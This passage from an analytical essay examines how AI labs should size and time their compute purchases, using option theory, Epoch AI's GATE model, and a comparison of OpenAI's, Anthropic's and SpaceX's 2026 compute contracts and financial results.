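A right to cancel helps most in a slump, because it doesn't depend on finding a tenant. In the example it raises average profit by $27 billion, so a lab that isn't worried about ruin should pay at most that much for it, and a lab that is worried could pay more. Whoever takes on the risk will charge for it. Investors in Anthropic's chip leases wanted 8.5% a year on the debt that Broadcom didn't guarantee, against 5.75% on most of the rest, though part of that difference reflects who gets repaid first. The right is worth less if the supplier can cancel too, because the supplier is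 most likely to take the machines back during a shortage.

### When falling prices reward waiting

Supporters of the compute-first strategy cite exponential growth as a reason to hurry, but the price of computing also falls exponentially, which is a reason to wait.

In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out, half in jest, when an astronomer should go to the beach instead of starting a calculation. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take *N* months on today's computer takes *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months on one bought after *s* months. The time until it finishes is therefore

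*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest when *s* = 26 × ln(*N*/26), where 26 months is the time in which computing power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the job would take less than 26 months on today's computer, the astronomer should start at once. If it would take 41 months, the astronomer should wait a year, buy a better computer and compute for 26 months, finishing about three months sooner than by starting at once.

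Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the current improvement in AI chips at 49% a year. At that rate, waiting for better chips finishes a job sooner only if the job would take more than 30 months, rather than 26. Training runs take months, so delaying one would only make it finish later. A five-year job with a fixed budget would finish nine months earlier if the lab waited 21 months to buy its machines.

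Unlike a buyer with a single job to finish, a lab wants machines that earn money, and it loses sales every month it goes without them. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, computing that takes $100 of chips today will cost $67 next year. A buyer who waits saves $33, plus perhaps $6 of interest, but gives up a year of earnings. Buying now is better if the chips would earn more than $39 in that year after running costs. At that rate, they would recover their purchase price in about two and a half years. The chips in the earlier depreciation example, which brought in $40 a year for each $100 spent, would barely exceed the $39 threshold.

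When a lab should order also depends on how quickly the earnings from a unit of computing grow, because the machines arrive later. Suppose the computing that $100 buys today would earn only $10 a year. If those earnings didn't grow, falling prices alone would make the purchase worthwhile in 3.4 years. If they doubled every year, it would be worthwhile in about a year and three months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt data center at 2.1 years, so the lab can wait more than a year before ordering in the first case but should have ordered already in the second. If earnings grew by about 28% a year, the lab should order now.

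Total demand for AI is growing far faster than 28% a year, but the relevant number is how much each unit of computing earns. That can fall even if demand triples, if supply grows faster still. Rents for old chips rose in early 2026, a sign that a unit of computing was gaining value, at least for a few months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), also estimated short payback periods for new AI data centers, but it used the prices and utilization of the time, and a glut would lower both.

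Chips have also improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A lab that waited through 2023 saved almost nothing, while one that waited in mid-2024 could have saved about half. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had told large customers to expect prices to rise more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027, because memory had become more expensive. A buyer who expects the price per unit of compute to rise that much should buy early, even if the machines would sit idle for a while. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the astronomers' argument, cautions that Moore's law only extends a past trend and will eventually break down, so a lab that plans around falling prices is relying on a trend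 just as much as one that plans around rising demand.

### Waiting for information

A lab may also want to wait because it will know more next year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this idea in "Investment Under Uncertainty" (1994). If a company can't undo an investment, being able to decide later is itself valuable, and the company gives that up by investing now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the theory to businesses adopting AI and concludes that a company should usually commit to a project only if it expects more than a small profit.

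Suppose a data center costs $100 billion and will turn out to be worth either $200 billion or $40 billion, with equal chances. The lab will learn which in a year. Building now yields an expected profit of $20 billion. If the lab waits, it builds only in the good case. With money next year worth 10% less than money today, and no other loss from delay, waiting is worth $45 billion. The lab should wait, even though building now is profitable on average.

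Delay usually costs a lab money because customers sign with rivals in the meantime. In this example, the lab should build now if a year's delay would cost it more than $56 billion in the good case. The strongest reply to the theory from supporters of early investment is that rivalry raises the cost of delay.

But rivalry doesn't always make companies rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, describes earlier models in which competitors all hold back when uncertainty is high enough. Helen Weeds, who developed one of these models, compares the companies to marathon runners who pace one another until the course ahead clears and someone sprints. Since 2023, the cloud companies' behavior has looked much more like rushing than holding back.

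*Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares committing and waiting with a third choice, a pilot, which costs less than full adoption and teaches the company something. For a lab, the nearest equivalent is to secure a site and its power supply before ordering the chips. Say that a year's delay costs $70 billion in the good case if the lab has done nothing, but only $20 billion if it has already spent $10 billion of the $100 billion on land and power:

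| Plan | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Build everything now | $20 billion |
| Do nothing for a year, then decide | $14 billion |
| Secure the site now, then decide on the rest | $31 billion |

The site costs little compared with the chips and takes longer to get, so paying for it early gives the lab a lot of freedom. That advantage disappears if the lab would go ahead whatever it learned. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who argue that a staged investment is an option only if the company has a secure right to continue, a limited loss if it stops and a real decision to make in between.

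Long lead times make it slow for a lab to check its returns before spending more. Epoch AI suggested that investors would raise spending in tenfold steps and check the returns after each, since a thousandfold jump could waste a thousand times today's budget. A lab can't check properly until the machines are running and the models have customers. If each step takes two years, a thousandfold increase takes six. A rival that skips the checks risks bankruptcy, but if it survives, it will be far ahead by then.

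### The GATE model

The newsvendor model takes demand as given, which is reasonable for one lab. But for the whole economy, building more compute could make the world richer and raise demand. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of this process, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model.

GATE has three parts. The first turns spending on chips and on hardware and software research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation. Once AI passes a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in the compute behind the best system lets it do the same additional share of the economy's tasks. For example, if full automation takes 10,000 times the threshold compute, each tenfold increase automates about a quarter of all tasks. The third part is a standard model of economic growth, in which AI "digital workers" join human workers. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit how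 much automating the others raises output. The economy then puts some of its extra output back into chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

In the model, existing compute loses 30% of its capacity a year, and adding more gets much more expensive the faster it is done. Under illustrative settings of the cost formula, doubling the world's compute within a year costs 2.3 times as much per chip as expanding slowly, and multiplying it by ten costs 37 times as much.

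*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that a hypothetical planner trying to give people the most consumption over time would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate plan was for $500 billion over four years. The biggest cloud companies were expected to spend about $750 billion on data centers in 2026, about 3% of the planner's figure for 2025.

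The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. By a crude calculation, if full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion to bring it forward by more than six months would pay off. For a company that could collect only a tenth of the value, the same spending would have to bring it forward by more than five years.

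Potlogea and Ho tested whether more realistic assumptions would close the gap. Adding an "R&D wedge", to account for companies capturing only part of the benefit of their research, barely changed the first year's investment. Uncertainty about how much AI can automate cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $15 trillion.

Neither test captures the problem a lab faces. The wedge lowers the return on research but not on chips, so the planner still collects the full benefit of running the machines. In the test of uncertainty, AI has a 50% chance of stalling after it has automated 30% of all tasks. In the default simulation, the world economy already grows by more than 20% a year at that level of automation, so even the bad outcome is a large success. The planner never faces a future in which AI is useful but customers pay too little to cover the chips.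 It also has no lenders, so it can't go bankrupt.

The model leaves out much else that would slow investment. It assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, and it omits shortages of training data and the time companies take to adopt new tools. Epoch AI called the $25 trillion result dubious, partly because GATE doesn't explicitly model lead times. The model also leaves out some things that would raise investment, such as improvements in all other technology, and critics who expect AI to speed up its own research find it too conservative.

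By default, Epoch AI's GATE model forecast that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. The hosts of the Empiricrafting podcast doubted this in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), advises against treating the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho still take them as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they can't fully explain why investors disagree with the model.

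That conclusion could be right but of little use to a lab. If most of the benefit of AI goes to its users, the world could gain from far more compute than any company can afford to order. Governments could close part of that gap by subsidizing data centers or guaranteeing their debt, but taxpayers would bear the loss if demand came late.

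## What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic ordered very different amounts of compute for 2025 and 2026, so their results offer a rough test of the two policies. The evidence about Anthropic is better because it had to disclose its accounts and main contracts before selling shares to the public, in a prospectus filed on October 26, 2026, and amended a week later. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its figures come from executives' statements and documents that reached the press.

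### The orders of 2025

OpenAI tripled its capacity to 1.9 GW during 2025 and announced deals for far more. That autumn Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, for roughly 30 GW. This is about $47 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI's estimates imply about the same cost for building a gigawatt and operating it for ten years. The $1.4 trillion therefore looks like the full cost of the capacity, much of which partners would own, rather than a bill with fixed due dates. Even so, it averages $175 billion a year, while OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025 was a little over $20 billion.

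Anthropic was more clearly smaller than OpenAI in spending than in computing capacity. OpenAI later estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, but 22V Research puts the figure at about 2 GW, which would make the two labs equal. *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, less than half of OpenAI's $16 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, about half its year-end run-rate because sales were growing so fast. Although it was the more cautious lab, it spent $1.59 on compute for every dollar of revenue.

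### Anthropic runs short

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. Stan notes that OpenAI presented this as scaling back. But the figure covers a shorter period than the $1.4 trillion and probably includes only what OpenAI would pay, so OpenAI could have announced it without canceling any deals.

Anthropic's revenue, meanwhile, more than doubled in the first quarter, to $4.7 billion, and its customers ran into usage limits and outages. It tried to buy more capacity from its usual suppliers, but Parekh reports that the big cloud companies weren't willing to provide as much as it wanted. They need chips for their own AI products and increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor. A lab that orders too little can't count on its existing suppliers to make up the difference.

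OpenAI sent investors its "Compute is the ballgame" memo in April, during this shortage. The company had already identified more than 8 GW of future capacity toward its target of 30 GW by 2030, and a source told Kim that it could see where another 14 GW would come from. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have only 3 or 4 GW by the end of 2026. Kim concluded that Altman's larger bet increasingly looked right. Two days before the memo, however, Anthropic had announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, more than three times its level at the start of the year.

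By then Anthropic was ordering compute on a scale closer to OpenAI's. Its 2026 agreements include up to 5 GW from Amazon and 5 GW from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Most of that capacity will take years to arrive, but in May Anthropic also rented machines from SpaceX that it could use almost immediately.

Anthropic's revenue then grew another 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, while compute cost $5.6 billion. The company made an operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) of $974 million, after losing about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. This fits Amodei's simplified model, in which a lab profits most when demand exceeds its forecast.

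### SpaceX's spare machines

SpaceX, a third case, built more compute than it needed. Its AI division, formerly xAI, built the Colossus data centers in Memphis to train and run its own models. By the time SpaceX sold shares in June 2026, it was describing its deal with Anthropic as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

The deal grew quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those that Anthropic published in October:

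| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic would pay in total | about $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give 90 days' notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |

In June the payment covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or around $5.30 per chip-hour, more than twice the top price labs were paying for H100s in March. Some of SpaceX's chips are newer and more powerful, so the real premium was smaller than the gap between those prices, but it was probably still large. At the October rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX almost as much each month as it spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter.

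Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX told regulators that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was so scarce. That is true in a shortage, but in a glut Anthropic would be the one to cancel, and SpaceX would have to find new customers while other compute providers were also looking for them.

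For now the rentals are paying off for SpaceX. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, which was more than the US government supplied. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company that quarter, which Parekh credits to its AI business. Google also rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and it too can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

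SpaceX ordered too much compute and still made money, which supporters of early building can fairly cite. But it made that money by renting compute to other companies. Its own models didn't attract enough use to fill the machines, so having the compute was not enough to win customers. The rental income also depends on a shortage that may not last and on two renters that are both building their own data centers.

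### OpenAI raises its plan

OpenAI's moderation lasted about five months. In July its projection of compute spending through 2030 rose from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month, which the Financial Times obtained, put the figure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan cautions that the larger figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase since February may come from counting more kinds of spending.

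The presentation also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in over those five years, down from a May projection of $305 billion. Stan explains that spending can rise while the shortfall shrinks because partners finance much of the construction. Their borrowing doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow, although OpenAI's payments will eventually have to cover it.

OpenAI expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it would rise 77% a year and total about $760 billion over the five years. Together with the $278 billion burn, that would let OpenAI spend a little over $1 trillion, leaving about $180 billion for everything except compute and infrastructure.

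OpenAI's plan is very sensitive to the timing of revenue growth. If revenue stayed at $36 billion in 2027 and then followed the same path a year late, OpenAI would take in about $310 billion less by the end of 2030. If it couldn't cut its spending, its cash burn would more than double, to about $590 billion.

OpenAI kept ordering compute, even after it lowered its revenue figure. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In October it put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). In November it signed a six-year deal for another 457 megawatts, a small order compared with its others, with TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips (Dina 2026,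 *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

### The third quarter

Anthropic's advantage narrowed in the third quarter. The adjusted figures below leave out employees' stock pay and, for Anthropic, some charitable charges:

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic: compute cost per dollar of revenue | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Anthropic: operating profit | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
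| Anthropic: adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI: revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI: adjusted operating profit | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| OpenAI: adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its losses, but its losses still exceeded its revenue. Stock pay cost it another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

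Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, about a third of the previous quarter's rate, while its compute costs rose 77%. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. It said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares became more valuable as the company did.

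The donation charge and the premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute were each probably enough to turn a profit into a loss. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic didn't publish the compute premium, but any premium above 13% would account for the whole loss. If the machines cost 50% more than they would have under a long contract, the premium came to about $1.7 billion for the quarter, or 10% of revenue.

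That $1.7 billion, or about $7 billion over a full year, is part of the price of having ordered too little compute. Ordering too much could have cost more. If Anthropic had committed in advance, at long-term prices, to all the compute it used in the third quarter, it would have owed about $33 billion a year, on the same assumption about the premium. Anthropic had reportedly budgeted for at most fourfold growth in 2026. If revenue had quadrupled from 2025's $4.6 billion, it would have reached about $18 billion, some $15 billion less than the compute bill alone.

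The comparison leaves out the customers Anthropic lost during the spring shortage, and nobody outside the company can estimate their value. If those customers would have brought in more than about $8 billion of profit, the larger order would have been the better choice even in that disappointing outcome. Anthropic also had the option of paying a premium only because SpaceX had machines to rent.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with leased chips in partner-run data centers, through a program called Anthropic Direct. It secures the sites and power early and delays ordering the chips until it has a better idea of how many it needs. This resembles the staged approach that did best in the earlier example, where a lab could secure a site before buying chips. However, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX could end its two agreements by early April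 and late May 2027, before much of the replacement capacity is due.

### What each total counts

Both labs have had several totals attached to them, and the differences come mostly from what each total includes:

| Lab and total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $1.4 trillion | autumn 2025 | about 30 GW over eight years, apparently at full cost |
| OpenAI, about $600 billion | February 2026 | target for compute spending through 2030 |
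| OpenAI, $856 billion | July 2026 | planned spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030, signed or not |
| OpenAI, $730 billion | November 2026 | signed contracts at face value, including optional maximums |
| Anthropic, $542–567 billion | October 2026 | compute and infrastructure deals that start between 2026 and 2031 |
| Anthropic, up to $750 billion | October 2026 | cloud contracts, chip leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
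| Anthropic, $672 billion | November 2026 | signed contracts at face value, including optional maximums |
| Anthropic, $895 billion | November 2026 | all purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not begun, to 2045 |

The $895.4 billion comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus and includes deals it signed in October. In the week between the original filing and the amendment, its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The total excludes contracts with no fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

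AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) is the most useful source for comparing the labs because it counts both in the same way. By its count, Anthropic's signed contracts are only 8% smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI's contracts are mostly with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion), and Amazon (most of the rest).

The gap is wider for the years to 2030. Anthropic has committed about $447.5 billion for that period, roughly half of what OpenAI planned to spend. But Anthropic's figure includes only signed deals, and the company still has time to order compute for 2029 and 2030, so the gap will probably shrink.

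### Who can leave

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion is in agreements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that begin only if the supplier obtains financing, a building or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't lease a site. Such agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay in the year to September 2027.

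AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and finds no such contracts for any other buyer. Most of OpenAI's terms are secret, so they may be no looser.

Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June 2026, according to Kahn. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about 40 times as much through 2030. Two customers provided around a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year, and Parekh writes that some large customers, including Microsoft and Meta, have since cut their spending on its models. Anthropic is trying to close the gap in commitments by offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years.

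So far, though, customers who could leave have mostly bought more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. That rate will fall as growth slows, but it is why the company thinks it can sign long contracts without matching commitments from buyers.

Anthropic's compute bill for the next year, $69.8 billion, almost exactly equals its annualized third-quarter revenue, so if revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would spend all of it on compute. The bill then rises to an average of about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Revenue would have to grow about 70% from its third-quarter level to cover compute alone.

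Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On November 18 it priced its share sale at $83 a share (Anthropic 2026), so the 956 million shares it sold itself would bring in about $79 billion before fees. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). A lab with that much in reserve can safely order far more compute than Anthropic could have in 2025, so its larger commitments don't necessarily mean that Amodei has given up on caution.

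### Why the labs are hard to compare

Anthropic spent less on compute than OpenAI, grew faster in the first half of 2026, and reached an operating profit. It then paid extra for capacity it had not ordered in time, and now has nearly as much under contract as OpenAI. These events don't establish that ordering less was the better policy, or that Anthropic has admitted a mistake, because the labs differ in much more than the size of their orders.

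In the third quarter, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion and OpenAI an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, a gap of about $13.4 billion. Roughly half of the gap came from OpenAI's revenue, which was $7 billion lower, and the rest from its costs, which were about $6.4 billion higher. Even with Anthropic's costs, OpenAI would have lost about $4.5 billion. Part of the revenue gap exists because the labs count sales through cloud partners differently.

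The labs also have different customers. Usage-based fees, mostly from businesses, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI serves more than a billion people a week, most of whom pay nothing, and in August its advertising business was on course to bring in only about $1 billion a year. A gigawatt of compute used to answer free users' questions earns much less than one used to write code for companies, no matter which lab ordered it or how early. Free users may become valuable later, and investors interviewed for *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) thought OpenAI's consumer business could be a hidden strength.

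Model quality seems to explain the changes in growth better than compute does. In the third quarter Anthropic added a great deal of compute, but its growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', including OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic that quarter, helped by new models and price cuts. Having more compute may have made the price cuts possible. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

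Financing from partners also complicates the comparison. Forlini reports that Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion for Anthropic's infrastructure, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. According to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), Oracle is raising the money for much of OpenAI's capacity and said in November that it had secured enough for its current round of investment, partly from its own suppliers. If one of these investments fails, the loss may appear in a partner's accounts before the lab's.

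Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic can't isolate the effect of order size as well as an experiment that randomly assigned large or small orders to many similar labs and kept them from affecting one another. There are only two labs here, and each chose its order based on its own prospects and backers. They also affect each other constantly. OpenAI's price cuts put pressure on Anthropic's prices, and its large orders may have left less capacity for Anthropic to buy. SpaceX's lack of caution was also part of the reason Anthropic could be cautious.

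The timing also limits what the results can show. Apart from short-term rentals, the labs ran in 2026 on machines ordered in 2024 or 2025, when each lab had well under 2 GW most of the time. Most of the hundreds of billions of dollars now under contract pays for capacity that arrives in 2027 or later.

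## How to judge a compute commitment

Since most of the capacity under contract has yet to run, anyone judging the orders now has to work from accounts, contracts and press reports. These allow several useful calculations:

| Measure | Formula | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-to-compute ratio | revenue ÷ compute spending in the same period | whether sales cover the largest cost |
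| Gross margin on inference | (revenue − cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue | how much of each sale is left for research and other costs |
| Share of capacity in use | chip-hours doing work ÷ chip-hours paid for | whether the lab bought more than it needs |
| Revenue per gigawatt | a year's revenue ÷ average gigawatts that year | whether a gigawatt earns more than it costs |
| Coverage of commitments | (cash + contracted revenue) ÷ payments due in a period | how long the lab could pay if sales disappointed |
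| Cancelable share | commitments the lab can end ÷ all its commitments | how much the lab could shed in a slump |
| Payback time | upfront cost ÷ (yearly income − running costs) | whether machines earn back their price while they are still useful |

### How each measure can mislead

Anthropic publishes its revenue-to-compute ratio as "compute efficiency" (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The ratio was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra's *Anthropic* puts it at 1.72 in the third. A ratio above 1 is not enough for a profit, because a lab also pays salaries and other costs. In the third quarter Anthropic needed about 1.8 to cover all its costs, or 1.5 excluding stock pay and donations. A lab can also raise its ratio by cutting research, but that may reduce its later sales.

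Accounting also affects the ratio. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud platform that keeps $25, and the lab spends $40 on compute, the ratio is 2.5 when the lab books the full price and 1.9 when it books only its own share. Anthropic books the full price, as *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) emphasizes, but OpenAI doesn't.

Gross margin makes a lab look much more profitable. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn. That is a margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, and most of the rest went to research. As in Amodei's simplified model, the two measures are linked:

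revenue-to-compute ratio = share of compute serving customers ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Anthropic used 27% of its compute for customers at an 85% margin, which gives a ratio of 0.27 ÷ 0.15, or 1.8. If it had used only 15% for customers at the same margin, the ratio would have been 1, and it would have made a large loss.

Labs don't publish the share of their capacity in use, and the figure would be hard to interpret if they did. High use doesn't prove that an order was wise, since a lab can fill any number of machines with free users or low-value experiments. Low use isn't always a bad sign either. In *Building abundant intelligence*, Friar reports that better software around GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled the model's score on a public set of reasoning puzzles while using a sixth of the output tokens. A lab that made such an improvement across its products would have better products and idle machines.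 Demand also varies over the day. If peak demand is twice the average, a lab with just enough machines to serve the peak will use only half of them for customers on average.

Revenue per gigawatt depends on an estimate of capacity, which can be badly wrong. If Anthropic's capacity grew at a fourfold annual pace in 2026, its run-rate revenue at the end of July was $21 billion per gigawatt using OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's starting capacity, and $14 billion using 22V Research's. A gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the higher figure would mean a comfortable surplus and the lower one perhaps none. Dividing a growing lab's annual revenue by its year-end capacity also understates revenue per gigawatt, because many of the machines arrived too late to earn much that year.

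How well a lab's funds cover its commitments depends on the period measured. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and about $79 billion of that went to the company. Together with its earlier cash and credit and $13.8 billion of contracted revenue, this gives Anthropic roughly $240 billion. That is 3.4 times what it owes in the year to September 2027, but about half of what it owes by the end of 2030.

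The calculation leaves out sales made without a contract, which are most of Anthropic's sales, and all costs other than compute. A stress test can include both. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion. It would owe $447.5 billion for compute and infrastructure and spend perhaps $78 billion on everything else, leaving a gap of about $237 billion. Its cash and credit come to about $226 billion, so it could pay its bills for most of that time without any growth. The money would run out sooner if Anthropic also had to pay for contracts that have no fixed dollar amount.

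The share of a compute commitment that can be canceled depends on which contracts and payments are counted. Tully finds that 70% of $630 billion in contracts can't be canceled, which leaves 30%. The figures in 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026) put the share at 24% of the full $895.4 billion, a total that includes deals that still depend on preconditions, and at only 6% of the payments due within a year. These figures also count contracts that suppliers can cancel, such as SpaceX's, and a supplier's right to leave reduces Anthropic's commitment without making Anthropic safer.

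Payback time applies to whoever owns the machines, which is usually a cloud company or a group of investors. A gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner rents it out for $13 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI paid in 2025, the result depends on what happens to the rent:

| Yearly change in rent | Time to earn back $38 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years |
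| Falls 20% a year | 4.7 years |
| Falls 30% a year | never |

In the last case, rent drops below running costs after about eight years, with more than $4 billion of the investment still unrecovered. The cost of the same computing has been falling by about a third a year, so rents could fall that fast in a glut. A payback time based on constant rent therefore assumes that the shortage will continue.

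### Anthropic's second quarter with lower prices

Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, a ratio of about 2.1. If its prices had been a third lower and customers had used the same amount, revenue would have been $7.7 billion. With the same compute bill, the ratio would have been 1.4. Anthropic's total operating costs were $10.6 billion, so its $1.0 billion operating profit would have become a loss of $2.9 billion. A price cut of just over 8% would have eliminated the profit.

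Lower prices normally bring more use, which also takes more compute. Let *p* be the price cut, *v* the increase in use and *s* the share of compute that serves customers. The new ratio is

old ratio × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *v*) ÷ (1 + *s* × *v*)

After a one-third price cut, use has to rise 50% to restore revenue. With *s* at 27%, compute spending then rises by about 13%, and the ratio recovers only to 1.8. Use has to rise about 84%, rather than 50%, to return the ratio to 2.1. Anthropic could avoid the extra compute spending by moving machines from research to serving customers, but it would then have less compute for its next model.

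A one-third cut is a severe test, since Anthropic's price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters cost it only about 5% of second-quarter sales. But OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% in July, which suggests that a larger fall is possible if competition continues.

The ratio of 2.1 was also unusually favorable. According to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quotes, Anthropic's fee was reduced in May and June while capacity was still arriving. Analytics Drift (2026) warned in May that this would make the quarter look better than it otherwise would. Even if Anthropic had paid the full $2.5 billion fee for those two months on top of its actual costs, its ratio would have been 1.4, so the discount can't explain the whole improvement since 2025.

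Even short-range forecasts of the ratio of compute spending to revenue were poor. In May, Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents of each dollar of second-quarter revenue on compute, according to Quartz (2026). The actual figure was 48 cents.

### OpenAI's bill in 2030

OpenAI plans for 30 GW by 2030. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, a full year of that capacity costs $300 billion to $450 billion. OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion, so the ratio of revenue to compute cost would be between 0.8 and 1.2. OpenAI's spending plan, which totals $856 billion over five years, implies a similar cost. If compute spending triples to $48 billion in 2026 and then grows at a constant rate, it would reach about $370 billion in 2030.

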